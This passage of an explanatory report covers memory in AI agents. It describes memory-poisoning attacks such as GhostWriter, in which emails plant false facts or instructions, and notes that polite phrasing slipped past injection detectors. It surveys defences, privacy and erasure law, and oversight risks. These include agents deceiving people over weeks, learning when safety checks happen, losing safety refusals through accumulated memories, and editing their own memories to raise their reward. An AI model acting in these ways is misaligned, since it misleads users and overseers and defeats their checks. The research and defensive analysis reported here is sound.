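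The delay also makes an attack harder to notice and investigate. Microsoft (2026) adds in its June guidance on protecting AI memory that assistants usually write memories in the background, so users have no obvious moment to object. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia warns that testing an assistant in a single sitting reveals very little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.

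### GhostWriter: attacks by email and calendar

Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker access to the memory store or let the attacker talk to the agent. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a weaker attacker who could only send the user emails and calendar invitations. They call the attack GhostWriter.

Researchers at New Mexico State University built a simulated office assistant and tested it with five memory designs (A-Mem, ExpeL, Letta, Mem0 and MemoryOS) and four language models. Each assistant first processed five days of invented emails and meetings, so its store already held ordinary memories. In each of 16 scenarios, the researchers sent one harmful message meant to make the assistant give wrong information, reveal private information, secretly report the user's activities to an outsider, or exceed its authority. They later made a normal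 request on a related subject. They ran every scenario five times.

The assistants stored the harmful content 98% of the time on average. Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite what they receive, sometimes left it out, while the other three designs always kept it. The planted entry then changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time. The lowest rate was 28%, for ExpeL on Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues think the model was less likely to treat a planted entry as fact because ExpeL presents its memories as examples. But ExpeL also followed 92% of ordinary prompt injections, which mostly failed against the other designs, so it was not safer overall.

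The 60% figure probably overstates the risk from any one message. The researchers always made the request that the attacker had prepared for, but a real user might never make it. They also seem to have counted activation only when the search had returned the planted entry. If so, the share of all attempts that succeeded would be lower than 60%. The store held only five days of memories, so few entries competed with the planted one. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* mentions a similar criticism of MINJA, an earlier attack that succeeded more than 70% of the time, but under idealised conditions. However, an attacker can easily send many messages, and each stored entry may match many later requests.

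Software that detects prompt injection did little to stop GhostWriter. DataFilter, a model trained for this purpose, caught none of the harmful messages. PromptArmor, which in this test used a ChatGPT model to look for injections, caught 85% of the messages written as commands. It caught only 6% of those written as polite requests or false statements, partly because a false statement contains no command to detect.

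### Attempts outside research

Companies have already tried to plant memories in real assistants, mostly to advertise. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies used buttons that offered to summarise a web page but also contained hidden instructions for the assistant to favour them.

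Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. Success depended on the assistant and the date, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The harms Microsoft describes, such as a business losing its reserves on biased investment advice, are hypothetical. SecurityBrief UK reports that another Microsoft publication, *Cyber Pulse*, mentions a "fraudulent campaign" of memory poisoning by several actors. This may be the same activity, although "fraudulent" is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of the 31 companies as legitimate businesses.

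Researchers have also found weaknesses in finished products. Microsoft credits Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror with reporting the cases behind its June guidance. TechRadar lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products on which people have demonstrated memory poisoning. Kasabji tells IT Pro that attackers are not yet using the technique widely and that most demonstrations come from security researchers.

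Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (1 October 2026) warns that attackers already target AI systems, but its published attack figures don't show how often they target memory. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* gives the report's breakdown of attacks on AI systems in Microsoft's Azure cloud over 90 days. Malicious links passed through model and tool output made up 52% of the activity, attempts to bypass safety rules 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. Memory poisoning has no category of its own and could fall under several of these.

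### Recording where each entry came from

A defence can start by storing the source and date of every entry. Forcepoint, a security company whose proposal TechRadar describes, would also record whether the user has confirmed the entry and give each entry a risk score. Kasabji recommends that entries from less trusted sources expire unless somebody reviews them.

A memory system has to keep the label through later processing. If it merges a developer's instruction with a claim from a customer's ticket, the combined entry should carry the customer's lower level of trust. Otherwise, the claim will look more reliable than it is. Labels offer less protection against insiders. The attackers in Torres and colleagues' work included employees and contractors, whose messages would normally count as fairly trustworthy.

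### Screening before writing and after searching

Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, checks entries when the assistant saves them and again when it retrieves them. It has three policies for saving. The most lenient asks a language model whether the information will be useful. The middle one has the model score each entry from 0 to 1 on its utility, trustworthiness, type and origin, and then calculates two numbers:

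usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The software saves the entry only if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. Instructions get the highest score for type and facts the lowest, while the user gets the highest score for origin:

| Entry | Type | Origin | Vulnerability | Passes the vulnerability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the user | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | yes |
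| Instruction from an untrusted sender | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | no |
| Contact details from an untrusted sender | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | yes |
| Fact from an untrusted sender | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | yes |

A false fact therefore passes the vulnerability test regardless of who sent it. It could still fail on usefulness, but an entry the model rates as essential scores at least 0.6 for usefulness, even with no trust. This may help explain why the middle policy still let in 70% or more of the planted entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

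Under the strictest policy, a model scores each entry on seven criteria, including possible harm, source, and conflict with other memories. The policy rejects an entry outright if the potential for harm is too high. A second model then checks whether the entry's text has manipulated the first. With GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this policy cut the share of planted entries that reached the store to an average of 15%. With Llama, the smallest of the four models, 77% still got through because Llama had trouble with the detailed format.

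AM-Sentry's retrieval screen uses a model to discard entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With this screen and the strictest saving policy, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour less than 12% of the time with three of the models and 20% of the time with Llama.

The defence made the assistants only slightly less useful. In the detailed results for A-Mem, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen reduced the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant still chose the right tool about as often as before. Usefulness fell more with Llama, because it rejected many legitimate memories even under the lenient policy. Every check also requires at least one extra model call.

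The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker might get around the checks, and that they chose the weights in their formulas by intuition. Their test of usefulness covered only a simulated week, which may not have included the unusual but genuine messages that a strict filter would block.

*MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) adds the option of sending doubtful entries to a person for review. The software also checks whether a new entry would weaken security and how many other parts of the system depend on it. The best version made the right decision for 91.7% of entries. All four versions caught every outside threat serious enough to quarantine.

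Forcepoint would also hold back any entry that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it. This could stop a false supplier from replacing a real one, but genuine updates contradict old entries too, so the research group would have to confirm each change to its significance threshold. Similarity scores are also a poor way to detect contradictions.

### Separating trusted from untrusted entries

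The billing agent could keep two stores, one for developers' instructions and test results and one for anything a customer wrote. The agent could learn from a ticket in the second store that a refund had failed, but could not take the company's refund procedure from it. The software would mark the ticket as quoted material when putting it in the context window.

Microsoft argues that ordinary software should enforce such boundaries, because instructions to a model are not a reliable security barrier. Software can guarantee that a customer's text never enters the developers' store, but the model may still follow an instruction in the quoted ticket because it reads the customer's text and the developers' text in the same context window.

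### Limiting what a recalled entry can trigger

Because some planted entries will get through, a system also needs limits on what the agent can do with them. For example, the billing agent might use any entry to draft a patch but need a developer's approval to issue a refund or change a customer's bank details. Kasabji recommends that a person approve payments, contracts and other irreversible actions, so that no single poisoned memory can cause them.

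Such approval works only if the agent can't skip it. According to Mondaq, the *Digital Defense Report* calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", partly because the system under attack often decides when to ask for a review. A fixed rule in the payment software, such as requiring approval for every refund above a certain amount, doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

### Rolling back

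Deleting a poisoned entry may not undo its effects, because a false claim or faulty rule can reappear from the summaries or trajectories it influenced. To clean the store, a developer needs a record of which entries came from the original message and which later entries the agent wrote while using them.

Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs. Microsoft aims to trace a memory from the content Copilot read to the later conversations it influenced. A simpler option for a developer who can't trace the planted entries is to restore a copy of the store from before the attack, but this also removes every good memory saved since. Neither method can take back an email the agent has already sent.

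Some software hides memory entries instead of deleting them. In the MemberJunction software framework, agents can see only notes marked "active" or "provisional", according to its *Agent Memory Guide*. Marking a note "revoked" removes it from use immediately but keeps it for investigators. This is useful after an attack, but it does not satisfy a request to erase personal data.

### How private information leaks

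A shared memory store can reveal one person's information to another even without an attack. Suppose the billing agent's record of a repair includes a customer's name and payment history, and another customer later reports a similar fault. The search could return that record, and the agent could include details from it in its reply. Filtering by account before the search prevents this, provided the software, not the model, applies the filter. Preventing leaks between one user's tasks requires a similar separation, such as one memory per project.

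Attackers can also steal conversations. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Microsoft found a malicious browser extension collecting ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations. The extension had more than 600,000 installations and affected almost 10,000 organisations. It did not target memory, but memory can make a stolen conversation more revealing because an assistant may repeat details from months earlier.

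Several harmless entries can also reveal something sensitive when combined. An assistant's memory might include that its user has an appointment every third Tuesday, asked which foods to avoid with a certain drug, and asked about sick leave. None of these entries names an illness, but a model that reads all three could probably guess the illness. A filter that checks each entry separately for health information could miss this.

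### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers stored memories that relate to an identifiable person. Article 5 requires an organisation to collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, keep the data accurate, and store it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. If an assistant still describes a divorced user as married, the organisation responsible for the data may therefore be breaching the accuracy requirement. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, which is relevant to both poisoning and leaks.

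Articles 15 to 17 of the GDPR give people the right to see their data, correct it and, in many circumstances, have it erased. Under Article 12, the organisation normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. Article 9 restricts the use of data about subjects such as health, religion and political opinions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes data that reveals such information only indirectly, so Article 9 could apply to the three entries that hint at an illness.

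The right to erasure has exceptions. Article 17 allows an organisation to keep data it needs for a legal obligation or claim. An opinion article in Observer promoting user-owned storage points out that companies may keep chats for legal reasons even when users have turned their history off. In May 2025, for example, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve new output ended that September. Microsoft 365 applies the same retention rules to memories as to email, so a company that must preserve an employee's mailbox for a lawsuit may have to preserve the memories too.

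### Following one deletion request

Suppose the customer whose subscription caused last month's renewal crash asks the billing company to erase her data. The company would probably start with the raw log, which contains her original complaint, but her name or account number may also appear in error messages, test results and the patch. A search for her name would miss lines that contain only her account number. Backups may hold older copies until the company overwrites them, and tax law may require it to keep her invoices.

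The company then has to check what the agent wrote from the log. A summary might include her name and the date she subscribed, so the company should delete or rewrite it. The company can keep the general rule that renewals must fall in the month of purchase, because it identifies nobody. If the company deletes the summary but leaves the log, a background process could recreate it from the log.

Each deleted text may also have an embedding in the search index. Some databases only mark an embedding as deleted and remove it later, when they rebuild the index. In 2023, John Morris and his colleagues trained a model that recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings, though longer texts were harder to recover. Systems such as EM-LLM also store attention keys and values computed from the original text, and these need to be deleted with it.

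If the company has trained a model on its past repairs, the weights may contain traces of her data too, and there is no separate entry to delete. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. California amended its privacy law the same year to clarify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

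The surest way to remove her data from the weights is to return to a version of the model saved before it was trained on her records and repeat the later training without them. For a large model this can be very expensive. Machine unlearning is cheaper. It adjusts the existing weights so that the model stops producing the information, but the weights may still contain it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and his colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, the average rose to 83%.

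The company's training method therefore affects how easily it can comply. If it had used LoRA, it could discard the added weights and train new ones without the customer's records.

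## What an agent's memory means for human oversight

The billing company has to search the agent's record for a customer's data, but that record is also its best way to check what the agent has been doing. A developer who wants to know why the refund code changed last Tuesday can look up the failed tests and the agent's reasoning from that day in the episode store. But the agent also reads this record before new tasks, which affects what it does next. DeChant argues that episodic memory will therefore make agents easier to oversee in some ways and harder in others. He acknowledged in 2025 that many of the risks he described had not appeared in deployed systems and that some readers would find them speculative, but researchers have since tested some of them.

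### Four risks

An agent can deceive people without any memory, for example by denying everything, but keeping up a false account for weeks is harder because it has to remember both what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is indirect evidence, because a scratchpad is closer to working memory than to a record of past events. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that unwanted goals they had given agents by prompt could carry over between sessions through memory. Auditing or removing the memory reduced this but did not stop it.

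Agents may also retain things that people want forgotten. DeChant gives the example of a household robot whose memories let one family member spy on the others. Companies and governments could want such memories too. This is the least speculative of his concerns, because assistants have already had leaks and failed deletions.

Another risk is that nobody can predict which memories an agent will collect or how it will use them. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's apartment. Later, when asked to bake, the robot goes in and takes some, because it never understood that the owner had permission. He also points out that many examples in the context window can override a model's safety training, and suggests that recalled episodes could do the same by accident.

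DeChant's last concern is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. An agent that remembers its past work would know more about its users and its own abilities, and might learn when safety checks usually happen. He argues plausibly that memory would increase situational awareness, but the experiments he cites don't test this because they used models without episodic memory. Their results also conflict on how much awareness those models had.

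### What people could gain

Nobody can watch everything an agent does while it manages a power grid, so people will have to rely on its record of what it did. An authority could also inspect an agent's record to check, for example, that a buyer was using exported technology only for peaceful purposes. Nobody can explain why an agent did something without an accurate history of what it did.

These benefits depend on what the record contains. *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that a typical agent log stores text without its source, time or level of trust. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes also recording how each memory has changed, when the agent retrieved it and what it later influenced. Without this information, the billing company could see that the agent had changed the refund code, but not which memory led it to do so.

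DeChant's most original point is that an agent's own history is easier to withhold from it than other knowledge. Developers can't reliably remove facts from a model's weights, and an agent with internet access can look up almost anything public. But its past work isn't on the internet, so whoever controls its memory store can decide what the agent knows about its past. In a workplace, though, other records also contain that history. The billing agent could reconstruct much of last month's repair from the ticket and the code's change history, so the company would have to restrict access to those too.

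### Whether experience weakens safety training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory can undo some of the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs, saved the strategies it learned, and was then asked to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of attempts that succeeded in producing harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because the agent failed at many of the requests it no longer refused.

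In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then abruptly got worse by round 60. Shao and colleagues found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. They used only ten test requests at each stage, so the timing is uncertain. The memory that seems to have caused the change was accurate, so a check for false entries would not have caught it.

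Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models with memories that came only from harmless tasks. With a fixed store of past workflows, every model carried out more harmful tasks on all three of their tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. They also tested all seven with ReasoningBank, which keeps adding lessons as the agent works. To check whether a longer prompt was enough to cause the change, they took five of the models and replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each of these five carried out:

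| Model | Web, no memory | Web, memories | Web, longer instructions | Household, no memory | Household, memories | Household, longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
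| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Length therefore explains little of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and concluded that the memories mostly described how to get things done and rarely when to stop. However, in 18% to 39% of these cases in the household test, the memory mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which allowed a harmful task to succeed when it would otherwise have failed. Part of the increase therefore reflects greater skill rather than greater willingness. Most of the increase also came early, and the rates then stayed high, so "drift" may suggest a slower change than the one the researchers observed.

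### Separating memory from other changes over time

An agent can also behave worse over time because its work has changed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse. As the emails became more sensitive, safety violations accumulated both for an email agent with memory and for one without it.

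Researchers gave eight memory designs the same 40 harmless requests after every 200 tasks, without saving the answers. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory gave an unsafe answer, the same model without memory gave a safe one, and the unsafe content came from a memory. For example, an assistant in a medical practice might reveal one patient's details to another. Violations generally increased as the memory store grew. In two simulated workplaces, designs that searched widely through old memories reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent memories mostly stayed between 10% and 20%.

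These rates are much higher than a company should expect in ordinary use, because the requests came from a set that had already caused at least one design to fail. Randomly chosen requests produced the same upward trend at lower rates. The method also does not count any violations that memory may have prevented.

A separate test used two platforms, including OpenClaw, whose agents work on a user's own computer. Each agent had saved a note describing a routine that would expose passwords or similar credentials. Al-Tawaha and colleagues left the note unchanged and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of memories about routine software work. Exposure rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the danger. The results could mean that the extra text distracted the models from their safety instructions or that it made handling credentials seem normal. With only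 20 requests, the exact rates are uncertain.

A company that tests an agent with an empty memory store therefore learns little about how safe the agent will be after six months of work. The company could repeat the tests with a copy of the current store. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that examines the retrieved memories before the model answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical test and 98% in a university registrar's office, but judging from its published scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.

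### DeChant's four principles

DeChant proposes that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, that users should be able to add and delete them, that memories should be detachable from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. Current designs satisfy these principles to different degrees:

| Form of memory | People can interpret it | Users can add and delete | Detachable | Agent cannot edit it |
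|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text log that software writes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if software blocks changes |
| Text files that the agent writes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cached attention keys and values | no | yes, by whole event | yes, but only the same model can use them | yes |
| Weights changed by training | no | not reliably | only if the added weights are separate | yes, unless the agent controls training |

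Although a person can read any line of an agent's memory store, nobody will read a hundred million tokens of logs to check all of it. DeChant accepts summaries and answers to questions as indirect ways to interpret memories, provided they are accurate. He would like users to be able to ask "what was different this time?" and get an answer drawn from several episodes.

He also suggests adding records of bad actions to warn an agent away from them. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar by letting agents remember harmful requests they had refused. This limited the rise in harmful actions, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A user who adds warnings would need to check both effects. A single text entry is easy to delete, but summaries and other copies of it can remain.

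Besides allowing deletion, detachable memory makes it easier to tell which violations memory caused. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this by running the same model with and without its store. That comparison is much harder if the experience is in the model's weights.

### Agents that edit their own memory

DeChant worries that an agent whose reward depends on its own account of its performance could increase that reward by changing its memories instead of doing better work. He accepts that something has to shape an experience when it is first stored as a memory, but he doesn't want the agent to change the memory afterwards.

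Many agents now break this rule. OpenClaw's agents read and write their memory files directly. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes tools that let an agent overwrite, extend and delete parts of a private working memory. According to Huang and colleagues, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train agents to manage their memories. This training encourages any edit that raises the reward, which would be dangerous if the reward depended on records the agent could change.

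The argument for letting agents write their own notes is that this helps them finish long tasks. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested agents whose context was replaced partway through a task, so that they had to continue from files they had written. Erasing those notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and substituting notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5, so the agents were clearly using what they had written. The experiment did not compare these notes with a log kept by software, so it doesn't show that agents need permission to rewrite their history.

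Letting agents edit their own memories can also hurt their performance. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gave agents running on four models full freedom to inspect, revise and delete their memories. All four at first performed better than they did without memory, but then declined. One fell back to its level without memory, and another did worse than it did without memory.

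A compromise is to keep two records. The billing agent could write its plans and rules in a file it can change, while the surrounding software adds every command, patch and test result to an append-only log that the agent can search but not alter. If the agent later replaced its note about the failed accounting tests with "28 February always works", a developer could find the original results in the log.

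*Is this machine playing?* (2026) has a similar arrangement, with an episodic file marked "append-only" and a separate file of general knowledge. After each reset, the agent sees all of the general knowledge but only a one-line summary of each episode, which saves space in the context window. The "append-only" label is just an instruction, so a company that relies on the episodic file for oversight should also enforce the restriction through file permissions or keep the file on another machine.

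*LEDGER* (2026) lets the model propose facts but uses explicit rules to determine which value is current, which source takes priority and what to delete. One version also keeps the raw conversation. People still need to be able to delete entries from an append-only log, for example when a customer asks for their data to be erased. *Eywa* (2026) links each derived memory to its source and aims to keep every source record removable.

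An append-only log protects the evidence, but it would not have prevented the changes that Zhao and colleagues measured, because even an accurate record of harmless work can make an agent less cautious.

### Why a readable memory does not explain an action

Suppose a developer finds the rule "never move a renewal to 1 March" in the billing agent's memory store and sees that the agent chose 28 February. The rule may have caused the choice, but the model might also have chosen that date because of its training or the code in its context window. The developer can use the log to confirm that the rule was in the context window too, but not that the model used it.

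In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering agents' memories and measuring how often the agents still succeeded. When agents had both trajectories and summaries, damaging the trajectories usually lowered success considerably, while damaging the summaries made little difference. In ReasoningBank, which gives agents only summaries, removing the summary section lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but filling it with meaningless symbols had little effect. The agents seem to have benefited more from having the section than from its contents.

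The pattern was weaker on difficult exam questions, where agents were about equally sensitive to both kinds of memory. An agent's behaviour can also change without affecting its success rate, since the agent may reach the same result by a different route. Even so, the summaries in a memory store, which people find easiest to read, may be the part that least explains what an agent does.

These results also make the safety experiments harder to interpret, since those experiments used ReasoningBank too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the memories with longer instructions rather than with meaningless text in the same section. Some of the increase in harmful actions could therefore have come from including a section about past experience, regardless of its content.

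The sources attached to a memory can also mislead a developer. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that a model may leave out some of the evidence for a memory it writes, or combine individually well-supported facts into a claim that isn't well supported. To test whether the rule about 1 March mattered, a developer could run the refund task several times with and without it.
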